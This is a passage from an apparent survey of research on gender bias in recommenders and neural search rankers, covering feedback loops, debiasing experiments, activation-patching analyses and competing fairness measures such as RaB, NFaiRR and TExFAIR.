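### Which parts of the loop researchers have observed

The simulations' results are only as reliable as their assumptions about how people respond to recommendations. Researchers have observed several steps of the feedback loop in real data or in experiments with people. Ekstrand and Kluver trained recommenders on real reading records and saw how the output changed, and Agan and colleagues' film experiment showed that a biased order changes what people choose.

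Kay and colleagues found that search results can also affect people's estimates of women's share of occupations. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) found that image search results track gender inequality across countries and can shift viewers' hiring judgments.

These studies do not observe the last step of the feedback loop, in which a site trains a new model on the changed behaviour and the group disparity grows as a result. The studies by Chaney, Mansoury, Tsintzou, Akpinar and their colleagues only simulate that step. To observe it, a platform would have to keep successive models and their training data, and ideally compare them with a model trained on choices from randomly ordered lists. Without that comparison, a growing disparity could also reflect changes in the users or the available items.

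### When users prefer the biased version

Users' reactions may also undo a correction. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a system that recommends college majors based on what people like on Facebook. One version learned separately from women's and men's choices. The other learned from everyone, and the team removed gender from the users' vectors. They subtracted the average man's vector from the average woman's to get a gender direction, then removed the part of each user's vector that lies along it. For example, if the gender direction is (1, 0), a user with the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

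The first version recommended computer science and mechanical engineering only to men. The second recommended computer science to men and women about equally often. The researchers randomly assigned nearly all of 202 students to one of the two versions and asked whether they would consider each recommended major. With "yes" scored as 1 and "I don't know" as 0.5, the average was 0.372 for the stereotyped version and 0.279 for the fairer one.

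Students gave an average score of 0.364 to majors they thought their own gender dominated, and 0.23 to majors they thought the other gender dominated. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of unconscious bias, but students may also avoid a major because they expect to feel isolated or badly treated there. Only 18% of participants said they were still open to suggestions about their major, so most were judging careers they had little intention of pursuing.

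*The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations* (Krause, Göritz and Gratz, 2025) points out that the comparison between the versions is also flawed. The fairer version learned from more people and ignored a major's general popularity. Students may have disliked its suggestions because they were obscure, rather than because they were less stereotyped.

Krause and colleagues therefore repeated the study with two versions of one model, which recommended adult education courses to 762 people in an online experiment in German. The training data showed clear gender differences. When a class on baking a vegan Black Forest cherry cake was on offer, women chose it 38% of the time and men 9%. The model scored each course on its general appeal, plus its extra appeal to women or to men. In one version, the team set both extras to zero to remove the gender pattern, which hardly affected accuracy in tests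 on existing data.

On average, participants again gave higher ratings to the version that kept the gender pattern. But only women significantly preferred it, while men slightly preferred the corrected version. Women made up 74% of the people in the training data, so they may have preferred the uncorrected version because it predicted their tastes more accurately, rather than because they like stereotyped courses more than men do. A short explanation of gender bias did not significantly change the ratings.

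Both studies asked people for their opinions but did not retrain a model on the answers. The students' scores still give an idea of what retraining might do. If the fairer system recommended 100 majors that students associate with their own gender and 100 that they associate with the other, then at the average scores above, students would accept about 36 of the own-gender majors and 23 of the others. Own-gender majors would make up 50% of the recommendations but 61% of the positive labels, so a model retrained on those labels would learn the stereotype again.

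Tsintzou and colleagues found a similar effect in simulation. They reordered each round's recommendations so that the preference ratio matched that of the users' choices. This greatly slowed the growth of strong preferences but did not stop it. Users were less likely to accept the items that the reordering had moved up, so their recorded choices became more one-sided than the lists they had seen.

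A model that adjusts acceptances for how often it showed each item would avoid part of this problem, because frequent exposure would no longer count as appeal. It would still learn that students more often accept majors associated with their own gender. Engineers could reapply the correction each time they retrain the model, but if the company judges its recommenders by acceptance rates, the fairer one will score lower in every test.

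## Do search models learn gender bias from their labels or from elsewhere?

A recommender can learn entirely from users' choices, but a modern search model learns much about language in pretraining, before it is fine-tuned on relevance labels. Gender bias can come from the pretraining, from the labels or from the documents the model searches.

Suppose a search for "duties of a nurse" returns mostly passages about women. The model may have learned to favour them from pretraining text that links nursing with women, or from labels made by people who preferred those passages. Or most nursing passages in the collection may mention women, so that even an unbiased model would return mostly those. The results look the same in all three cases, but better labels would fix only the second. To tell the sources apart, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed.

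### Counting "he" and "she"

In *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) ran 1,765 queries on MS MARCO, whose labels are the passages that editors had marked. Annotators had judged the queries, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect", to be gender-neutral. Rekabsaz and Schedl then checked the top results for 32 male words, such as "he" and "man", and 32 female ones.

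In the simpler version of their measure, a passage has a male score of 1 if it contains any male word and a female score of 1 if it contains any female word. Otherwise the score is 0. Rank bias (RaB) compares the averages over the top results:

RaB = average male score − average female score

If four of the top ten passages contain male words and three contain female words, RaB is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Another version uses the logarithm of how often each word appears, so repeated words count for more. Average rank bias (ARaB) is the mean of the RaB values for the top result, the top two, the top three and so on, which gives the highest results the most weight.

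Rekabsaz and Schedl compared six neural rankers with BM25, a keyword formula that scores passages by the query words they contain and learns nothing from labels. The neural rankers were trained on MS MARCO's labels and then reordered BM25's results. The table shows RaB for the top ten results of some of these models, along with their retrieval quality, measured by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). MRR is the average across queries of 1 divided by the position of the first passage marked relevant.

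| Model | RaB, top ten | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.039 | 0.192 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.047 | 0.240 |
| PACRR | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| ConvKNRM | 0.045 | 0.268 |
| BERT-Base | 0.056 | 0.342 |
| BERT-Large | 0.052 | 0.353 |

All the models' results leaned towards men, and the neural rankers' results leaned further than BM25's in nearly all 96 comparisons. The difference is small for any one user. Replacing BM25 with BERT-Base shifts the balance towards men by about one passage in every six searches.

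Rekabsaz and Schedl also tested whether pretraining adds to the bias. Four of their neural rankers started from GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from a large body of text. The researchers retrained these rankers on the same labels, starting from random vectors instead. Bias was as high or higher with GloVe in 53 of 64 comparisons. For example, MatchPyramid's RaB was 0.047 with GloVe and 0.040 without it, which is almost as low as BM25's. Pretrained vectors seem to contribute some of the bias.

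The study provides much less evidence about labels, because all the neural rankers learned from the same ones and BM25 differs from them in many ways besides having no training. The measure also doesn't account for how often the collection mentions each gender, as the researchers acknowledge. If MS MARCO mentions men more often than women, a ranker whose scores don't depend on gender will still have a positive RaB. The researchers also drew their queries from those with the most lopsided results, so the figures may overstate the bias in ordinary searches.

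### What the documents contribute

In a later study, *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (2021), Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl separated the effect of the collection from that of the ranker. They used 215 neutral queries, such as "how important is a governor?", for which two researchers agreed that biased results would be socially harmful. A passage scores 1 (fully neutral) if it has at most one gendered word or equal numbers of male and female ones. It scores 0 if it has more than one gendered word and all are for the same gender. Rekabsaz and colleagues averaged these scores over the top ten results, giving higher positions more weight, and divided by the best average that any reordering of BM25's top 200 passages could achieve.

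They then calculated that passages drawn at random from the whole collection would score 0.971, and that BM25's top 200 passages in random order would score 0.948. BM25's actual order scored 0.786, and two small BERT rankers scored about 0.85. So the passages that match these queries are only slightly more gendered than the rest of the collection, and most of the drop happens when a ranker selects the top ten.

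BM25 doesn't use labels, so they can't explain its drop. The passages that best match a question about governors may describe a governor as a person, while weaker matches only mention the office. BM25 does worse than the neural rankers here, the reverse of the 2020 result, partly because measuring neutrality is different from measuring a male lean.

Rekabsaz and colleagues also moved the passages that editors had marked to the top of each list. Neutrality rose by 0.023 for BM25 and 0.006 for the BERT rankers, whereas it should have fallen if the editors had favoured gendered passages. This suggests that the labels are not the source of the bias, but the evidence is weak because moving one or two marked passages changes little of the top ten. The test also can't show whether editors preferred passages about men to passages about women.

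The collection matters more when its balance changes a lot. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, built a small collection of 176 passages about men and 176 about women. A retrieval model picked one passage for each question, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", and a language model used that passage to name someone. When the researchers changed the proportions of passages about men and women but kept both models fixed, the gender balance of the answers changed roughly in proportion.

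### Pretraining against fine-tuning

Fabris, Purpura and colleagues (2020) compared search systems that used the same pretrained word vectors, with and without relevance training. In *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement*, they ran 249 queries on about 528,000 news documents and measured how strongly the gender associations of a query's words predicted those of the results. Some connection is reasonable, since a search for "postmenopausal estrogen" should return documents about women, so they used a perfect search engine as their baseline, one that returns exactly the documents assessors judged relevant.

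A system that compared averaged word vectors, with no relevance training, had a connection 84% stronger than the baseline. Two neural rankers that started from the same vectors but trained on labels exceeded the baseline by only 6% and 28%, and BM25 exceeded it by 11%. Fabris and colleagues conclude that training taught the neural rankers to rely less on the gender information in the vectors. This is plausible, but the rankers also had a different design from the untrained system, which could explain some of the difference. The baseline is a perfect engine as defined by the assessors' judgments, so it would include any stereotypes in those judgments.

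The team also removed from the vectors the direction that best separates words such as "he" and "she". This reduced the untrained system's excess from 84% to only 62%, because other directions also contain information about gender. Removing the direction made no difference to the ranker with the 6% excess.

Studies outside search disagree about whether fine-tuning overrides bias from pretraining. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that biases from pretraining can survive fine-tuning on data that don't contain them. In tests of text classifiers, *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) attributes most of the variation in bias to the fine-tuning data, but changing those data affected only models that had not been pretrained. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites a result from vision models in which pretraining bias mattered only when the fine-tuning data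 were scarce or biased.

Kim and colleagues show that fine-tuning can override pretraining if the examples are one-sided enough. They trained a retrieval model to treat passages about women as correct and passages about men as wrong. On a scale from −1 (only men) to 1 (only women), its results went from −0.52 to as high as 1.00. Ordinary relevance labels are far less one-sided, so we need experiments that use realistic labels.

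### Why searches about men work better

In *Addressing Gender-related Performance Disparities in Neural Rankers*, Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2022) studied a different kind of bias, namely whether a search engine answers questions about women and men equally well. They used a classifier to find 1,405 female and 1,405 male queries in MS MARCO.

| Model | MRR, male queries | MRR, female queries | Male advantage |
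|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 0.407 | 0.340 | 19.7% |
| MiniLM | 0.491 | 0.429 | 14.5% |
| BM25 | 0.278 | 0.228 | 21.9% |

The researchers suspected that the training examples were the source of the bias. In MS MARCO, male queries share more words with the passages marked relevant to them than female queries do, which makes the match easier to learn. To test this, they sorted the training queries into bins by word overlap and kept equal numbers of male and female queries in each bin. This discards data, so they also tried filling the bins with artificial queries that a language model had written for existing passages.

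Both methods significantly narrowed the gap between male and female queries, and adding artificial queries narrowed it more. With the DistilRoBERTa ranker, the two groups ended up with similar scores, while average quality over all queries stayed the same. The pretrained models, the collection and the test queries did not change, so the training examples must have caused part of the gap.

The labels can't cause all of the gap, because BM25 has a similar one without any training. The queries' topics may explain this. All five of the paper's example male queries ask about a particular man, such as "how old is tom selleck?" Two of the five female examples are about pregnancy and mammograms. A passage that gives Tom Selleck's age will almost certainly contain his name, but a passage about the effects of pregnancy can use many different words. Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe the judgments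 as systematically favouring male queries, but the cause could be what people ask about women and men rather than how editors chose the passages.

### Changing the training examples

Two further experiments changed the training examples to reduce the lean toward male content in results for gender-neutral queries. *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022) changed the passages that a ranker learns to treat as irrelevant. Engineers usually pick these negative examples at random from passages that BM25 ranks highly but that are not marked as relevant. The team used 20 negative examples per query and chose the most gendered passages available for 12 of them. A higher proportion would have significantly reduced retrieval quality.

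*De-biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2023) added new positive examples. A language model wrote a query for every passage in MS MARCO, and a classifier sorted the queries by gender. The researchers paired female queries with male ones whose passages had the most similar psychological profile, based on 22 scores for traits such as emotion and drive. They added these pairs to the original training set at a ratio of 25%. At 35%, the loss of quality became statistically significant.

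The table shows the results for BERT-base. Male lean is ARaB for the top ten results, in the version that counts repeated words.

| Change to the training data | MRR, before and after | Male lean, 1,765 neutral queries | Male lean, 215 sensitive queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered negative examples | 0.369, 0.358 | 0.128, 0.097 | 0.028, 0.025 |
| Matched male and female pairs | 0.308, 0.300 | 0.072, 0.059 | 0.029, 0.019 |

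Both changes reduced the male lean and lowered retrieval quality by about 3% on MS MARCO's standard test queries. The gendered negatives reduced quality more on the 1,765 neutral queries, where MRR fell by 6.5%. Unlike the classifiers in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, these pretrained models responded to changes in their fine-tuning data.

This doesn't show that the original labels caused the lean, since a method can reduce bias without reversing its cause. Training on gendered negatives seems to have made the ranker avoid any gendered passage. On the 215 sensitive queries, neutrality rose by 9%, but the male lean fell by less than 1% in the version that only checks whether gendered words are present. The method may also train a ranker to reject a relevant but unlabeled passage because it mentions a woman.

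The matched pairs are closer to a test of the labels, but the team did not train a ranker on the same number of unmatched artificial pairs, so the extra data alone may have reduced the bias. The matched pairs also left most of the psychological differences between results for male and female queries in place. The difference in emotional language shrank by 36%, and those in the three other categories by only 7% to 18%.

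Small starting values also make some percentages unreliable. Both papers report on a BERT-Tiny ranker with an MRR of 0.175 on the sensitive queries, but its male lean is 0.036 in the 2022 paper and 0.005 in the 2023 one. Both compare it with AdvBert, a ranker that Rekabsaz and colleagues trained to hide gender information from a second network trained to detect it. AdvBert's male lean is 31% lower than the original ranker's in the 2022 paper and 86% higher in the 2023 one.

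Researchers could test this more directly by fine-tuning the same pretrained model twice, once on the original examples and once on a copy with the gendered words swapped in a random half of the examples. The labels in the copy could not favour either gender, so any preference left in the model trained on it would have to come from pretraining. Researchers could measure that preference with counterfactual pairs, such as the freelancer profiles in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), which differ only in gender cues like pronouns and job titles.

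### Following gender through a model

Researchers can also look inside a model for the parts that respond to gender. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) examined five rankers that convert a query and a document into separate vectors and compare them. It used Grep-BiasIR, a dataset whose documents come in female, male and neutral versions. Many documents scored about the same in every version. Where scores differed, the neutral version usually scored highest, and the male version usually scored above the female one.

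The researchers traced these differences with a method called activation patching. A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. They ran the model on two versions of a document and saved the activations, then reran the lower-scoring version with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the other version. If the two versions score 70 and 72, and the replacement raises the 70 to 71, that activation accounts for about half of the difference.

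Activation patching measures a component's total downstream effect. Chen and colleagues added path patching to trace how that effect passes from one component to another. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) used the same method to work out how a different type of ranker computes relevance.

The difference between versions was already present in the input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each word before processing the sentence. It then passed through a few attention heads (components that combine information from different words) in the model's last layers, though in one of the five models the effect was spread across more heads. When the researchers replaced the output of these heads with its average, the score differences shrank, especially between male and female versions.

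Some of the largest differences between neutral and gendered versions remained in documents where the neutral word also appeared in the query, such as "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?" A document that uses "partner" matches this query better than one that uses "boyfriend", so part of the neutral versions' advantage is ordinary word matching. The same heads also gave more weight to the query's words in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones. They therefore carry information about both gender and relevance.

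Fine-tuning can change a model's input embeddings, and all five models had been through both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the role of the embeddings doesn't show that the bias comes from pretraining. The three models based on DistilBERT, a small language model, provide a better hint. The same two heads in the final layer were involved in all three, even though their fine-tuning data differed at least in part. Pretraining may therefore have determined where gender information travels in the model, but this doesn't show which stage made the male versions score higher. Repeating the analysis on the models before fine-tuning would help to answer that.

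### Turning gender down

Chen and colleagues then tried to control the models by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs. The vector was the average difference in activations between male and female versions, multiplied by a chosen strength. They tested this on 100 documents.

Steering the input embeddings shrank the score differences whichever direction the researchers chose, perhaps only because it added noise. Steering the attention heads gave more control, since one direction favoured the female versions and the other favoured the male ones. The method needs no retraining, but the researchers did not measure its effect on search quality, and they warn that it could also disturb word matching.

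Removing gender information can change a model's rankings if its relevance scores depend on that information. Suppose a model represents one document as (3, 4) and another as (1, 5), and the first number reflects gender. If relevance depends only on the second number, setting the first to zero doesn't affect the ranking. But if relevance is the sum of the two numbers, the scores go from 7 and 6 to 4 and 5, so the order reverses. AdvBert had a similar problem. The most neutral version of the larger AdvBert model raised neutrality from 0.854 to 0.931 but lowered ranking quality (NDCG) from 0.252 to 0.197. A milder version reached a neutrality of 0.900 with no loss of quality, so some gender information can be removed without harm.

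Another approach is to build a model whose gender information is easier to find. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (Afzali, Velae and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model that gives each word several fixed "sense" vectors, each for a different aspect of its meaning. The context determines each sense's weight. To find the senses most sensitive to gender, the researchers compared the vectors of word pairs such as "he" and "she". A sense separates the genders strongly if its vectors for the two words point in opposite directions. After fine-tuning the model on MS MARCO, the researchers halved the weight of the two most sensitive senses.

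This reduced RaB for the top ten results from 0.047 to 0.039, while MRR fell from 0.334 to 0.325. The small drop in MRR suggests that even these senses carry some information about relevance. Most of the bias remained, either because half the weight was still there or because other senses also contain gender information.

Before the correction, the Backpack ranker's RaB was about the same as BM25's (0.048 in this test). Training on MS MARCO's labels therefore doesn't always make a ranker lean further towards men than keyword search does. Afzali and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 ranker of similar size but did not report its bias, so it is unclear whether the Backpack design made a difference.

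The correction happens after training, so a search engine could adjust the weight of these senses for each query. This would be useful for a search about ovarian cancer, where the engine needs gender information to rank documents about women first. The bias tests covered only queries without gendered words, so they don't show how much using the reduced weight for every query would worsen the results of such a search.

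## How can bias be measured when the labels themselves are suspect?

Engineers usually test a ranking model on labels left out of its training data. If the same users or raters produced the training and test labels, both sets contain the same bias, and a model that reproduces it will score better than one that doesn't. Fairness scores based on merit have the same weakness, as the example of the four job applicants showed.

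Switching to another kind of label can change the bias without removing it. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows how this can happen in models trained on records of police searches. A model that predicts whom officers will search inherits their bias, while one that predicts what officers will find, trained only on the people they searched, can be biased in the opposite direction.

The same reasoning applies to hiring. Suppose employers hire a woman only if she is clearly better than the men they hire. The women they hire will then do better at work than the men on average, and a model trained on the performance of people who were hired may overrate other women. If the label also counts everyone the employers rejected as a failure, the model learns the employers' bias. LinkedIn's accepted messages are a similar label because they depend on a recruiter writing first.

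### When can a relevance score stand for merit?

Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, examine what a relevance score must do before it can guide a fairness measure. Researchers developed relevance scores to help searchers find useful items, but in fairness measures the scores determine how much attention each item deserves. These goals can conflict in hiring, for example, where recruiters benefit from seeing candidates who will stay in the job and candidates benefit from being visible to recruiters likely to hire them.

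Balagopalan and colleagues propose five conditions, which they tested by simulating clicks on two artificial datasets and one set of Wikipedia articles, all with relevance grades. The last column of the table applies the same conditions to the four applicants when employers discount group C by 40%.

| Condition | Requirement | Simulated clicks | Four applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | More deserving items tend to score higher | Met | Not met: S2 scores above C1 and C2 |
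| Consistency | Scores settle as the data grow | Met | Met |
| Stability | Retraining gives similar scores | Met | Met |
| Comparability | An item or group that deserves twice as much scores twice as high | Met for groups, not for items | Not met: group C averages 0.42 and group S 0.70 |
| Availability | Every item has a score, and the scores are distributed like the true ones | Not met | Not met: group C's scores are all too low |

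Scores can be consistent and stable but still wrong, so neither property shows whether they contain societal bias. Comparability matters most for measuring fairness between groups. In the simulation, the scores of individual items correlated only weakly with their true relevance (0.09 to 0.27), but the ratio between the groups' average scores was nearly right. Group fairness scores therefore changed little when the researchers replaced true relevance with inferred relevance. On one dataset, the score rose from 2.18 to 2.21, where 1 is fair. When the groups differed in size, the error reached about 0.12 and sometimes made a system look fairer than it was.

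This test was favourable to clicks because the simulated users had position bias but no group bias, and the researchers treated the datasets' grades as what each item truly deserved. Group membership bias would distort the ratio that came out right in this test.

### Is the difference a bias or a preference?

To apply these conditions, someone has to decide what each item deserves. Hiring has a shared standard for this. An employer is supposed to choose whoever would do the work best, and gender has no bearing on that. If female candidates get fewer clicks than equally good male candidates, the clicks are a flawed measure of relevance, even if the employer sincerely prefers men.

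A woman looking for a flatmate may prefer other women because she would feel safer, and her clicks then record relevance accurately. Vardasbi and colleagues left such choices out of their definition of group membership bias for this reason. But if most people with a spare room skip applicants with Muslim names, Muslims will have trouble finding somewhere to live, however personal each decision is. A platform could reasonably let the woman filter her own results and still stop its ranking model from learning from everyone's clicks to treat Muslim applicants as less relevant.

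Taste explains more of the group differences in podcast listening. Listeners don't have to give every podcaster a try, and if women play more true crime than men do, a recommender that learns this serves both groups. A group difference is harder to defend when a host's name or accent leads listeners to skip a show they would have enjoyed, because the listeners are worse off and the host loses an audience.

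One way to separate these cases is to ask whether users are happy with their own preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022) call a preference about a preference a meta-preference. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike something and wish they liked it. If a listener always skips female hosts and is sorry to learn it, a recommender that copies the habit goes against the listener's wishes. If the listener is content with the habit, the clicks are accurate. This test suits podcasts better than jobs, because an employer who is content to be prejudiced still harms the candidates.

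The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in *Revealed and Stated Preferences*, argues that what Facebook's users do is a much stronger indicator than what they say they want. People can give an answer without having to act on it, and may say what they think sounds good. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that automatic responses can be better than considered ones in predictable situations where people have had a lot of practice.

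Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) make a more basic objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach assumes a rational agent trapped inside a flawed psychological shell. If there is no such agent, a considered rating is just another response given in a different situation, and there is no special reason to treat it as the truth.

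Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can measure true preferences, but one of their examples suggests that designers may not need to. They imagine a "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, and so used to buy only a few small bags, but the pantry orders more and more large ones. Both the shopping and the eating are behaviour, and a designer can choose to follow the owner's plan to limit Doritos without a theory of the owner's true preferences. A gap between clicks and ratings likewise shows that two records conflict, and someone still has to decide which should count.

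### Five ways to look for bias

Researchers have used five designs that don't require the labels to be correct.

| Design | What it identifies | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Compare rankings with separately stated preferences | A group gap beyond what users say they want | Users answer honestly |
| Randomise group markers while collecting feedback | The effect of the marker on people's labels | The marker signals the group and nothing else |
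| Score counterfactual pairs | The effect of the marker on a trained model | Both versions are equally relevant |
| Compare group shares in the feedback and the output | Whether a model copies, weakens or amplifies a pattern | Both shares count the same kinds of items |
| Assume equal relevance distributions | The size of an overall discount in the labels | The groups are equally relevant overall |

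Agan and colleagues used stated preferences in their Facebook audit. Researchers outside a company can use this design because it needs only the rankings and users' answers. However, it depends on honest answers, and it can miss bias that users hold openly. If their considered answers are prejudiced, a ranking that matches them will show no gap.

Randomising group markers, as in the film experiments with made-up recommender names, is the most direct test of the labels. Random assignment makes quality equal on average across groups, so researchers don't have to measure it. But the design needs invented profiles or an artificial task, and its results may not hold for a live site. A name can suggest age or class as well as race. The design also measures only the effect of the marker. When people choose flatmates, for example, even a perfect experiment would not show whether that effect is a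 bias or a legitimate preference.

Counterfactual pairs, which Microsoft used on its advertising judges, can test a trained model for bias. They are easy to run in large numbers, but a gap between the results for a pair may come from pretraining rather than from labels. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a whole collection in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*. They swapped the gendered words and names in MS MARCO's passages, repeated the searches and measured how much the top ten results changed. On 215 sensitive queries, the overlap between the old and new results was 0.973 for BM25 and 0.951 to 0.960 for three neural rankers, where 1 means identical lists.

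The swap changed BM25's results least, although its original results were the least fair of the four rankers' by both of the study's measures. A ranker can therefore produce lopsided results without being very sensitive to gendered words. BM25 matches keywords, so replacing "he" with "she" should affect it only if the query contains one of those words. The test may also understate the neural rankers' bias, because a model may associate the word "nurse" itself with women, and swapping the pronouns around it doesn't remove that association.

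The fourth design compares the feedback with the output and needs only a platform's own records. One example is Tsintzou and colleagues' bias disparity, which measures only the bias the model adds, so a recommender that exactly copies severely prejudiced feedback gets a perfect score of 0.

Vardasbi and colleagues' correction for group membership bias assumes that relevance has the same distribution in each group. It is the only one of the five designs that estimates a discount from ordinary labels alone. It can mistake real differences between groups for bias, and it can also miss part of a real bias. Suppose women apply for a job only if they are highly qualified, so their average relevance is 0.8 and men's is 0.7. If employers discount women's relevance by 30%, women's average in the labels is 0.56. Dividing 0.56 by men's 0.7 gives 0.8, so the method will estimate a discount of only 20%.

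Randomised markers and counterfactual pairs would work well together. Researchers could collect people's choices on profiles with randomly assigned names, train a model on those choices, and have it score the same profiles with the names swapped. This would show how much of a known bias in the labels reached the model. Training a second copy of the model on choices made without names would help separate that effect from bias from pretraining.

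### One podcast app, three reference points

The choice of reference point can decide whether a recommender looks fair. Suppose women host 40% of the shows in a podcast app, and their shows get 25% of plays. When the app asks listeners which shows they would like to hear, 30% of their answers name shows hosted by women. The recommender gives women's shows 30% of its recommendations.

| Reference point | Share for shows hosted by women | Share of recommendations | Relative difference | The recommender looks |
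|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 40% | 30% | −25% | Unfair to women |
| Plays | 25% | 30% | +20% | Generous to women |
| Stated preferences | 30% | 30% | 0% | Fair |

Using the catalogue as the standard makes sense if shows by women and men are equally appealing on average. This standard ignores differences in taste, and the catalogue itself may be skewed if women have more trouble getting their shows made. Stated preferences reflect taste, but listeners can only name shows they have heard of.

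Plays depend on what the app has recommended in the past. Suppose all plays came from recommendations, and an older version of the app gave shows hosted by women only 20% of its recommendations. Those shows received 25% of plays, so listeners were a third more likely to play one when it was recommended than to play another recommended show. If the app had recommended shows in proportion to the catalogue, and listeners had responded at the same rates, shows hosted by women would have received about 47% of plays. By that standard, the recommender that appeared to favour these shows recommends them far too little.

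Even the 47% is uncertain, because the older version may have recommended only the best shows hosted by women, and other shows hosted by women might have done worse. To find out, the app would have to recommend some shows at random.

### Gender measures that disagree

Measures of gender bias in search results can disagree even when they use the same reference point. *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures* (Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022) compared three measures on BM25's results for 1,765 gender-neutral queries. Two were versions of average rank bias, which measures how far results lean towards men or women. The third was NFaiRR, the neutrality score that Rekabsaz and colleagues introduced.

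For each measure, the team sorted the queries by bias and split them into four equal groups. If the measures agreed, each group would contain the same queries under every measure. In the two middle groups, NFaiRR and the rank bias measures shared only about half of the queries, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They agreed more on the most and least biased queries. Reducing bias by one measure may therefore not reduce it by another.

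The scores also depend on which words are counted. All three measures use a list of about 400 gendered terms. When Klasnja and colleagues removed terms at random, the scores covered a narrower range, which made it harder to tell queries apart. They also found that each measure correlated most strongly with the number of male references in the search results, and suggested that NFaiRR may itself be biased. A simpler explanation is that the search results mention men more often, so most of the one-sided passages are about men.

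Abolghasemi and colleagues point out another problem with NFaiRR. It scores each passage separately, so a passage about one gender can't balance a passage about the other. For example, if a search for the best football player returns five passages about women and five about men, in alternating order, NFaiRR gives the list a score of zero, the same as a list of ten passages about men.

A proposed measure called TExFAIR evaluates the ranked list as a whole. It adds up the attention that male and female words receive, based on how common they are in each passage and how high the passage ranks. Suppose a list has two passages of 100 words, with four male words in the first and four female words in the second. With position weights of 1 and 0.63, male words receive 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 and female words receive 0.04 × 0.63 = 0.025, or about 61% and 39% of the total. Each share is 11 percentage points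 from an even split, and TExFAIR subtracts both gaps from 1, which gives 0.77. If some passages contain no gendered words, the measure shrinks the gaps in proportion to the attention those passages receive.

The correlation between TExFAIR and NFaiRR across queries was only 0.34 to 0.55, depending on the ranker and the set of queries. But BM25 was less fair on average than all ten neural rankers in the study by both measures. The two measures can therefore support the same conclusion about a ranker even when their results for individual searches conflict.

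In Rekabsaz and Schedl's study, BM25 had instead scored better on average rank bias, perhaps because scores on that measure can be positive or negative, so a search with results that lean towards women cancels out one with results that lean towards men. TExFAIR counts both as unfair. Abolghasemi and colleagues did not test whether people who read the results would agree with TExFAIR's scores.

### Asking a language model who a text is about

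Counting gendered words can also misidentify who a passage describes. *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical report about a nine-year-old who came to a clinic with "his mother". The male and female words balance out, so the passage counts as neutral, although the patient is a boy.

The researchers asked five language models to label texts as male, female or neutral, and compared the answers with human labels. The texts were the Grep-BiasIR documents and 893 passages from MS MARCO, each labelled by three crowd workers. The table shows agreement with the human labels (Cohen's kappa) for the word-count score used in NFaiRR and for some of the models and prompts.

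| Method | Grep-BiasIR | MS MARCO passages |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count neutrality score | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o, asked to give its reasoning | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, shown three examples | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shown one example | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shown no examples | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The best language model agreed with people more than the word count did on both datasets. The paper reports improvements of 58.77% and 18.51%, which are differences in kappa multiplied by 100, not relative gains. On the MS MARCO passages, 12 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt did worse than the word count. The researchers picked the best combination after seeing the results, so it may do less well on new passages. That combination labelled 82% of the passages correctly, while labelling every passage neutral would have been correct for 71%.

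A measure can also agree with these human labels without detecting bias, because the labels record whom a text is about. The guidelines told workers to mark explicit references to men or women and to treat words such as "nurse" and "soldier" as neutral. A medical report about a boy isn't biased just because the patient is male, and a text that stereotypes nurses without mentioning gender would count as neutral.

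When a language model labels texts by gender, its errors can make a balanced ranking look biased. Among Grep-BiasIR texts with gender stereotypes, Mixtral, one of the weaker models, identified 76% of the male ones and 63% of the female ones. If a ranker returned equal numbers of both, Mixtral would find about six male texts for every five female texts. GPT-4o was more accurate and leaned slightly the other way, identifying 92% of the female texts and 87% of the male texts.

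Better labels still leave a choice about what counts as fair. Mousavian and colleagues turned the labels into a score for ranked lists:

CWEx = α × neutral exposure − (1 − α) × |male exposure − female exposure|

The weight α determines how much neutral passages matter compared with the gap between men and women. On 20 neutral queries with human labels, MiniLM was the fairest of four rankers when α was 0.2 or 0.5, but BERT was the fairest when α was 0.7, even though the labels and rankings were the same.

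### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

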